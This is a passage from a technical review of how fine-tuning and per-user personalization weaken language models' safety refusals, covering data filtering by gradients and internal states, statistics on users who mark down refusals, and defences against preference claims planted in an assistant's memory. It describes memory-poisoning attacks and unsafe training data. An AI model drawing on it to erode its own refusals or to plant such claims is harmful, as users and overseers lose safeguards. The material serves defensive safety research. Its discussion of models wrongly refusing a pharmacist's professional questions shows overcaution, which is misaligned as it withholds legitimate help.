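Two later teams reran the gradient ranking. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on 1,000 Alpaca examples instead of 100 and measured harmful compliance on requests that fine-tuned models tend to answer. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 examples and had a judge score the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. They trained each model twice, once by changing all its weights and once with an adapter.

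| Team and model | Before training | After random examples | After the top-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Llama-3-8B | 11.3% | 25.0% | 49.0% |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 27.5% | 44.5% |
| Li and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 22.5% | 11.0% |
| Springer and colleagues: Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | 1.24 | 2.92 | 3.68 |
| Springer and colleagues: Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | 1.24 | 2.68 | 3.15 |
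| Springer and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | 1.11 | 1.76 | 3.70 |
| Springer and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The ranking beat random choice in five of the seven rows. It failed on Llama-3.1-8B, even though Alpaca contains examples that damage that model. A different ranking, developed by Li and colleagues and based on internal states, found 1,000 examples that raised the model's harmful-compliance rate to 49.5%. The first ranking also failed for the adapter on Llama-3.2-3B. This failure matters more here because a service that trains something for each user will probably train an adapter.

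Springer and colleagues also trained adapters on 100 random grade-school math problems. The harm score of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while that of Llama-3.2-3B stayed at about 1.1, so the effect depended on the model and not on the wording of the problems. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the model, specifically on its original safety training. Its experiments varied the data used for that training, and later fine-tuning did more harm when the two sets of data were similar, with differences in harm score of up to 10.33%.

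However, examples chosen using one model can also damage others. He and colleagues chose their examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the gradient-ranked set did more damage than random examples to Llama-3-8B (43.3% against 25.9%) and to Google's Gemma-7B (48.8% against 34.2%).

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its harmful-compliance rate from 6% to 76%, and training on the 100 examples that the gradient method ranked as safest still raised it to 53%. If random harmless data can raise the rate this much, removing the worst items can't be a complete solution.

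That training changed all the model's weights, and it was harsh. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so refusals were not the only thing it lost. Adapters were much gentler at first:

| Model, trained with an adapter | Before training | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

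These are probably the most useful numbers available for per-user adapters. Training on 100 harmless items did no damage to either model. After 5,000, one model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, although its MMLU score had fallen only to 65.3%. A provider that tests an adapter only once, when the user has just started, could miss this change. An assistant that keeps adding notes to a stored profile might start complying with harmful requests in a similar way, without any training.

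None of these rates is a reliable estimate for another service. Li and colleagues measured a rate of 9% after training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 random Alpaca examples. Guo and colleagues measured 76% with the same model and harmful requests, but a tenth as many training examples. The two teams used different judges, but their rates before training were nearly the same (5.9% and 6.2%), so the judges probably don't explain most of the gap. Differences in how they trained the model seem more likely.

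### Similar text, different effect

If the effect depends on the model, filtering by content should do little to prevent it. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested this on Tulu 3, a public training set of 939,343 examples. They had a judge model score every example for safety using a detailed rubric, removed the worst-scoring 20%, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on the rest. An automated attack on the resulting model succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% when they trained on the full dataset.

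Removing the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers lowered the rate to 37%. On a Llama model, the attack succeeded 38% of the time without filtering, 39% with the judge's filter and 30% with the gradient filter. The gradient filter and *DataShield* (2026) belong to a newer group of tools that score data by its predicted effect on the model.

Reddy and colleagues also compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave harmfully on questions unrelated to programming. The team scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of such harmful answers. The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 on a Qwen model and 0.865 on a Mistral model.

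The Qwen AUC shows that a single example is a weak signal. Under the bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations, and averaging 25 independent examples would raise the AUC to about 0.91. But both figures come from models that had already learned the harmful behavior, and a provider checking data before training doesn't have such a model.

### Why the effects don't simply add up

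The formula from He and colleagues describes one small step from the original weights. Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Springer and colleagues worked out what this can do. Let g be the gradient at the start and t the amount of training. Then

change in weights ≈ −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g

where ∇g describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Suppose that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions among the weights, and that g doesn't point along any of them. The first term then leaves refusals alone, and a check based only on the original model would find nothing wrong. The second term can still move the weights in a sensitive direction, because the path of training curves.

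That movement grows with t², and the loss of safety grows with the square of the movement, so early in training the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the amount of training would then do about 16 times as much damage. This would explain why safety can seem stable for a while and then collapse. It would also fit the results for the adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, which was fine after 100 examples and badly damaged after 5,000, though two points are far too few to test whether damage grows as the fourth power of training.

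The t⁴ result is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions. Springer and colleagues confirmed one of them, that safety depends on relatively few directions, but they didn't measure the curvature because it required too much computation. Their simpler score, which measures how far an update moves in the sensitive directions, mostly tracked harm when training changed all the weights, but not when it used adapters. For now, the theory gives good reason to distrust checks made only on the original model, but it doesn't reliably predict how much damage a particular adapter will do.

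It also doesn't explain why refusals are much easier to disturb than other abilities. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposals, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and that its effects are located in a small part of the weights. If the first is right, a model that learns to begin with "1." or "Sure" has already lost much of what makes it refuse.

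Guo and colleagues examined the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmless examples. The model still showed a growing tendency to refuse harmful requests as it processed them, but its tendency to comply had become stronger. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe version restored 96.9% of the original margin in favor of refusing. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-compliance rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The model could apparently still detect harmful requests but no longer responded accordingly, which suggests that a provider could often repair a bad update with a small number of safety examples.

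### The personalization tax

All of this comes from general fine-tuning data. Evidence from data about individual preferences is scarcer, but Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured what happens to personal reward models. They started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, then trained a separate copy for each user on that user's choices between two answers. They used three datasets:

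- Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each based on a different existing reward model.
- TL;DR has five real people choosing between summaries of Reddit posts.
- P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style.

One shared model trained on everyone's choices served as a baseline. The safety score is the share of comparisons in a public safety test in which the model prefers the right answer.

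| | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on which any users disagree | 87% | 49% | 100% |
| Accuracy at predicting users' choices, before training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Accuracy with individual models | 77% | 65% | 66% |
| Safety score before training | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Safety score with individual models | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| Safety score with one shared model | 83% | 87% | 70% |

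Safety fell on two datasets and hardly changed on the third, TL;DR. Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and say TL;DR was the exception because it left little to personalize. Its annotators mostly agreed, and a simple majority vote matched each person's choices 81–87% of the time. The individual models got no better at predicting those choices. On the other two datasets, the models learned a good deal about their users and lost some safety.

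The P-SOUPS result is the closest match to the problem of acceptable items adding up to an unsafe update. A preference for expert or informative answers is reasonable, and so is every choice that expresses it. But a reward model that learns to favor detailed, expert answers may also score a detailed harmful answer above a short refusal. Dong and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

The name "tax" is slightly misleading, because the shared model lost more safety than the individual models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, the shared model lost 22 percentage points of safety even though it learned nothing useful. Its accuracy ended at 49% because users' opposite preferences cancel out. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on preferences that have little to do with safety, and training a separate model for each user reduced it.

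The study is a limited guide to a real service. Two of the three datasets are simulated, and all three contain thousands of choices per user, far more than most people will ever make. A lower safety score also doesn't necessarily mean the user gets a harmful answer. If a service uses the reward model to choose among several drafts and every draft is a refusal, the user still gets a refusal.

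## Reading a user's ratings as a whole

A dislike of refusals is the easiest to look for of the patterns that appear only across many feedback items, because the provider already has the ratings. Refusal skew is the degree to which a user rates refusals lower than comparable users do. To measure it, the provider labels which of the model's answers were refusals, calculates the share of those that the user marked down, and compares it with the shares for comparable users. Most of the difficulty is in labeling refusals and deciding which users are comparable.

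### Labeling the refusals

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this overcounts refusals for some recent models and undercounts them for others. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with a judgment of each answer, using test prompts from public collections. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was 32.8% by phrase matching but 20.9% when the answers were judged, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave a rate of 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model tends to decline conversationally.

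So more than a third of GPT-5 mini's apparent refusals were answers. If users rate these like any other answer, counting them as refusals shrinks the measured gap between a user who hates refusals and everyone else by more than a third. A language model that reads the whole answer should label refusals more accurately.

The label should also record what produced the refusal. A classifier in front of Opus 5 blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts, and the model refused another 790. Both look like refusals to the user, who may give both a thumbs-down. Training the model on a thumbs-down for a block can't change the classifier, but it could teach the model to answer a request it never refused. If the classifier later fails to block a similar request, the model would then be less likely to refuse it.

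Some refusals have nothing to do with safety. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under two headings: "should not," such as revealing someone's private details, and "cannot," such as describing an event that happened after the model's training. A user who marks down 30 apologies about missing image tools hasn't shown a wish for harmful answers, so the provider should leave those ratings out of the count. The headings overlap, for example when someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image that the policy also forbids. For the paper, a person checked a language model's suggested labels for each of about 8,600 refusals, and four people independently relabeled 500 of them to see how far they agreed. A provider could check its own labels the same way.

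The hardest answers to label are those that give general information but leave out the usable part, without explicitly refusing. Whether these count as refusals matters because Zheng and colleagues found that people mind them much less than flat refusals. Refusals that gave a reason or offered a related topic fell in between. The nine models in the study also differed in how they refused. The GPT-4 models used flat refusals the most, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect. A user's share of thumbs-down can therefore change when the provider switches models, even if the user's tastes stay the same.

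### How surprising a count is

Suppose comparable users mark down 60% of the refusals they rate, and one user has marked down all five they rated. An ordinary user would do that by chance with probability 0.6^5, or 7.8%, so the provider has learned very little about whether this user is unusual.

Another user has given a thumbs-down in 57 of 60 ratings. The expected number is 36, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.8, so this user is about 5.5 standard deviations above average. The chance of an ordinary user reaching 57 is about one in two billion.

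That last figure is too optimistic because it assumes that every ordinary user has the same 60% tendency and that their counts differ only by chance. Real users' tendencies differ. If they vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the same count is only 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The table shows how often ordinary users would reach various counts under each assumption. The last column also assumes that tendencies follow a beta distribution, a common choice for shares.

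| Refusals marked down | Everyone has the same tendency | Tendencies vary by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 8 |
| At least 19 of 20 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 43 |
| At least 57 of 60 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 200 |

A service with millions of users would have many ordinary users with a count of 57 out of 60. Such a count reflects a real dislike of refusals rather than chance, but it is much more common than you would expect from the simple calculation.

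A provider can estimate the variation from its own records. Among users with 60 rated refusals each, luck alone would give the shares a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the provider observes 16.2 points, then about 15 points (√(16.2² − 6.3²)) must come from real differences between people.

### What ordinary users do

The 60% is an assumption, and the published evidence doesn't supply a better number. It depends heavily on how researchers collected the feedback.

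Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people test and compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. They took feedback from the user's next message instead of from thumbs ratings. "Great job!" counts as positive, and rephrasing the request as negative. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. Within each collection, the rate was about the same for answers that drew praise, answers that drew complaints and answers picked at random.

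Refusals weren't more common among the answers that drew complaints, so this comparison gives no sign that people complained about refusals more than about other answers. But it was a weak test. At a rate of 2.5%, a sample of 1,000 answers contains only about 25 refusals, so chance could hide a fairly large difference. The feedback labels were also noisy. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and when they checked it on full conversations, it caught 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

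When Liu and colleagues read the conversations, though, they found users praising the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing them. The requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than random ones. Counting refusals doesn't detect such praise, so the provider has to rely on screening individual items to catch it.

At these refusal rates, a provider may also have to wait a long time for enough ratings. If 1% of answers are refusals, a user needs 6,000 answers to see 60 refusals, and most people don't rate most answers. So a typical user's record will look more like 5 of 5 than 57 of 60.

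Votes show a much stronger dislike of refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed seven public datasets in which people chose between two answers. They trained a small model to find recurring differences between them, such as emoji or a refusal, and had a language model describe each difference. Then they estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for answer length. On LMArena, the site that the LMSYS conversations came from, refusing lowered the chance by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference in the dataset. The clearest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly picked the less safe one.

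Since both results come from one site, the method of collecting feedback probably explains much of the difference. A voter on LMArena sees the refusal next to an answer that may have complied, while someone in an ordinary chat sees only the refusal and may move on to another question. A provider that collects both choices and thumbs ratings therefore needs a separate baseline for each.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. The pattern reverses in HH-RLHF, where Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more helpful and less harmful answer. Complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. In PRISM, where annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion, declining to give an opinion lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Visitors to LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, may enjoy testing limits more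 than most people, so their ratings are a poor guide to what an assistant's average subscriber prefers.

A reward model trained on LMArena votes preferred the safe answer in 8.9% of the questions in a safety test, where guessing would give 25%. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on 1,000 comparisons in which an unsafe answer had most clearly beaten a refusal, the safety score rose to 46.2% and the model's other scores hardly changed. The votes came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of them had a large effect on safety. Reversing a customer's own votes would hardly count as personalization, but a provider could leave some of them out.

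### Choosing the comparison

The provider should compare a user's thumbs-down rate for refusals with their rate for other answers, because some people give a thumbs-down to almost everything. Suppose one such user marks down 95% of refusals and 90% of other answers, while a typical user marks down 60% and 20%. The typical user's odds of giving a thumbs-down are 1.5 for a refusal and 0.25 for any other answer, so they are six times as high for refusals. The harsh user's odds are 19 and 9, only about twice as high for refusals, so this user singles out refusals less than a typical user does. Users who rate answers only when something annoys them also have high thumbs-down rates, and the provider should compare them with people who have similar rating habits.

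For choices between two answers, Movva and colleagues have a formula that does much of this. They used it to find out which preferences differ most from person to person:

P(user u prefers answer A) = σ(α + β_u z + γℓ)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), as in a personal reward model, and ℓ is the difference in length. For refusal skew, z would be 1 if only answer A is a refusal, −1 if only answer B is, and 0 otherwise. β_u then measures the user's attitude to refusals. The formula assumes that these coefficients vary around a common average β with standard deviation τ. A user whose β_u is far below β has a large refusal skew. The formula includes length because refusals are usually short, so a user who likes long answers would otherwise seem to dislike refusals.

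Movva and colleagues applied this to the Community Alignment dataset, where people disagreed most about formatting. The value of τ was 0.42 for paragraphs versus bulleted lists and 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. To estimate each person's coefficients from 1 to 16 conversations, they started from the average and adjusted it based on that person's choices, which keeps a few ratings from counting too much. With the 15-point variation used above, the same approach gives an estimated true tendency of about 74% for the user with 5 of 5 and about 90% for the user with 57 of 60.

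It also lets a provider personalize only some features. Movva and colleagues recommend low-risk ones, such as formatting. A provider could learn that a user likes paragraphs while keeping the coefficient for refusals at the average.

### Two users with the same total

A pharmacist and a landlord might each mark down 57 of 60 refusals. The pharmacist asks about doses and drug interactions, and the model repeatedly misclassifies these professional questions as dangerous. The landlord keeps asking how to read tenants' private messages, which the provider's policy forbids.

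| | Pharmacist | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted refusals | 55 | 20 |
| Warranted refusals | 5 | 40 |
| Refusals marked down | 57 | 57 |
| Thumbs-down on warranted refusals | At most 5 | At least 37 |

The pharmacist's and landlord's ratings have identical totals, and any measure of refusal skew that ignores the requests gives both the same result. But at least 52 of the pharmacist's 57 thumbs-down are complaints about the model's mistakes. Only the landlord's data trains the model mainly against refusals it should keep. The model updated on the pharmacist's data still needs testing, because items that are acceptable individually can together weaken its refusals.

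A user with no skew can still supply unsafe data, because skew measures how unusual a person is and the model is trained on the ratings themselves. An ordinary user who ran into the landlord's 40 warranted refusals would give a thumbs-down to about 24 of them at the 60% baseline, and training on those 24 could make the model more willing to help with spying. The provider should therefore count the thumbs-down on warranted refusals as well as compare the user with other people.

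It should also choose the comparison group carefully, because the landlord may look average next to other users who ask how to get into someone's phone.

To separate warranted from unwarranted refusals, the provider needs a classifier that reads the requests, so the dataset-level check uses the scores from item screening. If the classifier had the same error rates as HaloGuard 1.0 on public tests, it would label about 7 of the pharmacist's refusals and 37 of the landlord's as warranted, so the two users would still be easy to tell apart.

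In practice they may not be. The model refused the pharmacist's 55 harmless requests, presumably because they look dangerous, and the same wording could easily lead a classifier to flag them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless requests that the model refused, the count of warranted refusals would be about 27 for the pharmacist and 44 for the landlord.

The classifier that caused a refusal would be the worst choice for judging whether the refusal was warranted, because it would count all its own blocks as warranted. The classifier in front of Opus 5 blocked 794 prompts, and 517 of them came from collections that label them harmless. Those collections include many prompts that only sound dangerous, so the share of harmless prompts among its blocks is probably lower in ordinary use.

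von Recum and colleagues left the question of whether a refusal was right out of their work, because the answer can depend on culture, law and personal views. A provider has an easier task, since its own policy sets the standard, but people should still review a sample of the labels.

The provider should calculate the baseline separately for warranted and unwarranted refusals too. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, motive made little difference overall, but participants who played a malicious role and were correctly refused reacted more negatively than those who played an innocent role and were mistakenly refused. If real users react the same way, warranted refusals will normally get a larger share of thumbs-down. A single baseline would then overstate the skew in the ratings of any user who had received many warranted refusals.

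### What a count of refusals leaves out

A user can also push a model toward unsafe answers without rating any refusals. On LMArena, avoiding sexual descriptions lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. To check whether this only reflected a dislike of refusals, Movva and colleagues removed every comparison in which either answer refused, 8.8% of the dataset, and the effect didn't change. Someone who always picks the more harmful of two answers that both comply would have no refusal skew. The provider can find such a user by running the same calculation on harm scores, counting how often the user picks the answer that the classifier scores as more harmful.

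The opposite mistake is to read a wish for harmful answers into a choice that had another cause. A refusal and a full answer differ in length, tone and formatting as well as in what they reveal, and one choice doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet. The standard preference model doesn't include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference as a possible reason.

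Wojtowicz and colleagues' method has a language model suggest reasons for many choices and condense them into 10 or 15 named preferences, and then learns only about those. It can also show people what it has inferred about them and let them make corrections. The researchers tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on movies with 449. Learning only about these preferences improved predictions of later choices, and corrections could improve them further.

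A provider could use the same idea to ask a user with a high skew whether the description "you prefer answers without safety warnings" is accurate. The pharmacist might reply that warnings are fine and that the trouble is with questions about doses. The method is weaker on chatbot answers, where the named preferences captured about 6% of the variation, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, movies and wines.

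### When a user's ratings change

The analysis so far has ignored when the user gave each rating. With dates, the provider can compare users with their own past, which removes the differences between people that made 57 of 60 less surprising. Suppose a user marked down 12 of their first 20 refusals and 19 of the next 20. That gap is about 2.6 standard deviations from the zero expected if nothing had changed. The provider should first check whether other users' ratings changed in the same weeks, since a new version of the model may have started refusing more clumsily.

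If this is the only user who changed, they may have a new job or a new opinion, or they may be sharing the account with someone else. For a stored profile, the new preference may even come from a document that another person wrote.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, studied how to tell such cases apart in an assistant with memory. For example, the assistant has recorded that the user wants detailed technical explanations. Weeks later, it reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. The new statement could be a genuine change, a remark about one meeting, sarcasm, or a line that someone planted in a file. The assistant has to decide whether to update its memory.

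Two facts are cheap to check when the sentence arrives. One is recency, the time since anything last confirmed the old preference. The other is the source, such as the user's own message or a retrieved document. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on what any rule can achieve with only these two:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine updates rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between genuine updates and the best imitation an adversary can produce. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

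Suppose the source is the only clue. Genuine updates come from the user's own messages 70% of the time and from documents 30% of the time. For planted claims, the figures are 40% and 60%. The distance is 0.3. A rule that accepts updates only from the user's own messages accepts 40% of planted claims and rejects 30% of genuine updates, so its errors add up to 0.7, which is 1 − 0.3. Accepting everything would reject no genuine updates but accept every planted claim, for a total of 1.

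To prove this, suppose a rule accepts a share g of genuine updates and a share p of planted claims. Its two error rates add up to p + (1 − g), which is 1 − (g − p). The gap g − p can't be larger than the distance, because the distance is the largest gap any rule can achieve. So a provider can trade one error for the other by being stricter or more lenient, but it can't lower the total below 1 minus the distance without more information.

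Hossain and colleagues measured the distance on 480 matched pairs of simulated conversations, one with a genuine update and one with a planted claim. It was 0.335 for their simulated adversary, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 0.665. A rule that accepted only what came from the user let in 20.8% of planted claims and rejected 45.6% of genuine updates, which matches the limit within rounding. A smarter adversary might reduce the distance by making planted claims harder to distinguish from genuine updates.

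Reading the whole history helps because two claims with the same source and timing can still differ in what came before them. A separate classifier that saw the full history had errors totaling about 0.33, half the total without it. Asking the user also helps, because the answer adds new information. Asking is worthwhile when the nuisance of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the chance of deciding wrongly without asking.

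### How CAPTURE works and how well

In CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a small language model extracts a possible preference from each message or document, along with how broadly it applies and how long it seems meant to last. A second component then reads the user's history and chooses one of six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular context, replace it, set the extracted preference aside, or ask the user. It asks when it is unsure, up to about once in 12 interactions.

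A claim that the system has set aside can't influence any answer, and it disappears after 14 days unless other evidence supports it. By default, confidence in a stable trait halves in about 69 days without confirmation, and confidence in a passing goal in less than a day and a half. The system needs two confident confirmations in separate sessions, or three in one session, to overwrite a stable trait.

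The main test used 480 simulated conversations from 96 simulated users. A planted claim counted as successful if it reached the assistant's usable memory and then changed an answer. The adaptive adversary knew the system's weights and adjusted its wording accordingly.

| Method | Planted claims that succeeded | Same, against an adaptive adversary | Genuine updates that answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
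| Trust the most recent information | 51.6% | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Accept only what comes from the user | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

CAPTURE was clearly better than the source rule against the ordinary adversary. It did slightly worse than the rule against the adaptive adversary, although the 2.6-point difference could easily be chance, and it still followed more of the genuine updates. Twelve outside testers who knew nothing about the design wrote another 240 attacks, and 18.3% succeeded. Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 real people over two to three weeks and planted claims in them afterward, and 12% of these claims succeeded.

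Many of the source rule's failures came from users unknowingly pasting in passages written by an adversary. The rule accepts these passages because they are in the user's own message. In these cases, 43.6% of planted claims succeeded against the source rule and 17.5% against CAPTURE. A provider that trusts all data because the user uploaded it would have the same weakness.

### When the user is the author

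CAPTURE's adversary is always an outsider, who can't log in as the user or answer the assistant's questions. Most of the method's protection disappears when the user creates the unsafe data, as the landlord does.

The source gives no clue, because every rating really does come from the user. Timing doesn't help either if the user's attitude changed at the same pace as any other change of taste. The theorem's distance then shrinks toward zero, the two error rates add up to at least 1, and a rule based on recency and source does no better than guessing.

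More history won't solve this, because the system is designed to detect genuine updates, which Hossain and colleagues define as cases where the user's preference has really changed and the user expresses or confirms it. A growing dislike of refusals fits that definition, and gradual change is one of the four kinds of genuine change that the system trained on. If CAPTURE learned this dislike, the result would count as a success toward the 83.5%.

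Asking the user fails in the same way. The landlord can truthfully confirm wanting fewer refusals, but the provider still won't know whether it is safe to grant that wish. Asking can still help the provider find a narrower wish, such as the pharmacist's, or notice that someone else has been using the account. The rule about repeated confirmations only delays a user who really wants fewer refusals.

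A provider can still apply the method to users' own ratings by labeling past updates as safe or unsafe, rather than genuine or planted, based on how the model behaved after each one. The same theorem would then limit any rule that used only a few facts about the ratings, such as the total number of refusals marked down. If safe and unsafe updates have similar totals, as the pharmacist's and the landlord's do, no threshold on the total can separate them. The provider would need new data, because CAPTURE works on text in memory, not on changes to a model's weights.

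One part of CAPTURE works no matter who the author is. The assistant drafts eight answers, and a separate safety classifier with no access to the memory scores each one. If every draft scores above a fixed risk limit, the assistant refuses, and nothing in the memory can change that limit. On a standard set of harmful requests, CAPTURE complied 8.0% of the time, versus 9.8% for the same models without personalization and 13.5% for the memory that favors the most recent information. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, CAPTURE's compliance rate tripled.

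## Predicting a dataset's effect before training on it

Training a model on 200 homework problems uploaded by a student may weaken its refusals, even though none of the problems involves a refusal. Counting ratings of refusals would not detect this. Before training, a provider can estimate the effect by running the problems through the model and comparing its internal state on each one with its state when it refuses harmful requests and when it complies with them.

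### From reference answers to a score

As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the internal state. Refusals and compliant answers tend to produce different lists, and the difference between them defines a direction. The basic check has four steps:

1. Collect about 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that refuses and one that complies.
2. Run the answers through the model, average the internal states of each group, and subtract the refusing average from the complying one. The result, v, points from refusing toward complying.
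3. Take the internal state h for each feedback item and compute h · v / |v|, the item's position along that direction.
4. Combine the scores, for example by averaging them over the user's dataset.

Suppose an internal state had only two numbers. If refusals average (1, 4) and compliant answers average (4, 0), then v is (3, −4) and its length is 5. A recipe that the user wants the model to imitate has the state (3, 1), so its score is (9 − 4)/5 = 1. This score alone means little, since any helpful answer may resemble compliance. But if the model's own recipe for the same request would score 0.78, the user's recipe pulls the model 0.22 toward complying.

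Anthropic researchers developed this kind of comparison in 2025 for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to produce the two groups of answers. Subtracting the direction from the model's internal state as it writes can suppress the trait, so the direction has a causal effect on behavior.

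A positive score doesn't prove that training will strengthen the trait. As *Where do LLM values come from* (2026) points out, the direction may include something generic that almost any dataset matches. The Anthropic team compared different datasets along the same direction, but to predict a new dataset's effect this way, a provider must first train the same model on known datasets. It could train adapters for a few dozen test users, measure each adapter's harmful-compliance rate, and learn which scores go with which rates.

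### One filter for several models

The same item can damage one model and leave another unharmed, so *DataShield* combines scores from Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, it first finds the three layers that most affect refusals. To do this, it scales each layer's weights separately, up and down by 10% or 20%, and measures how the number of refusals changes on 110 harmless requests that sound risky, such as asking for ways to "kill time".

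It then runs 100 harmful requests through each model, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. One average per group would lose much of the variety, so it keeps the 16 main directions of each group as the columns of two matrices, U_safe and U_unsafe. The score of an item with internal state h is

‖U_unsafeᵀh‖² / ‖h‖² − ‖U_safeᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

Each term is the share of h's squared length that lies along those 16 directions. If the shares are 0.40 and 0.35, the score is 0.05. *DataShield* averages the scores from the three models instead of building a single direction that they all share, which would be difficult because each model arranges its internal states differently.

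The researchers scored Alpaca, removed the top 20% of examples, and trained adapters on four models that they had not used for scoring. The table shows the harmful-compliance rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Top-scoring 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 76.0% | 70.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.0% | 36.8% | 14.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 51.3% | 49.2% | 23.8% |
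| Gemma-3-12B | 31.1% | 29.3% | 11.5% |

So the scores carry over to other models. The paper doesn't give the rates before training, so the table shows how much damage the filter avoided but not how much of the original safety survived. The benefit was smaller for the larger Llama-3-70B, which answered 37.8% of the harmful requests after training on filtered Dolly data, compared with 64.8% after random removal. It was also smaller for programming data, where filtering lowered Phi-3-medium's rate only from 58.4% to 47.1%.

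Training on math problems did little harm even without the filter. With a random 20% of the problems removed, the four models answered 3–8% of the harmful requests. The filter still discarded a fifth of the data because it ranks items against each other and cannot show that a whole dataset is acceptable. To judge a user's dataset, a provider needs a fixed threshold, set using updates whose effects it has measured.

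The items scored as risky often differed between individual models. Any two models typically shared about 60–70% of their top-scoring fifth, and the correlation between their full rankings averaged only 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. Averaging across models therefore helps a good deal, but a high score from one model is weak evidence about another.

### Tracing lost refusals to preferred answers

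*DataShield* works on demonstrations, which are requests paired with one answer to imitate. For a choice between two answers, a provider can subtract the model's internal state for the rejected answer from its state for the preferred one. The score then has the correct sign, positive when the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, and negative when the choice is reversed.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, used this difference in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* to explain a real failure. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. Goodfire collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterward, and averaged the difference in internal state between the two responses. It then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely they matched this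 average difference.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the training cut the model's harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut the model's harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced its math ability. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. One of these pairs was about a poem mocking a public figure's looks, which many providers would allow. Filtering didn't make the model refuse more harmless requests.

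Goodfire could build its direction only because the failure had already happened. A provider could build one from one user's failed update and use it to check other users' data before training.

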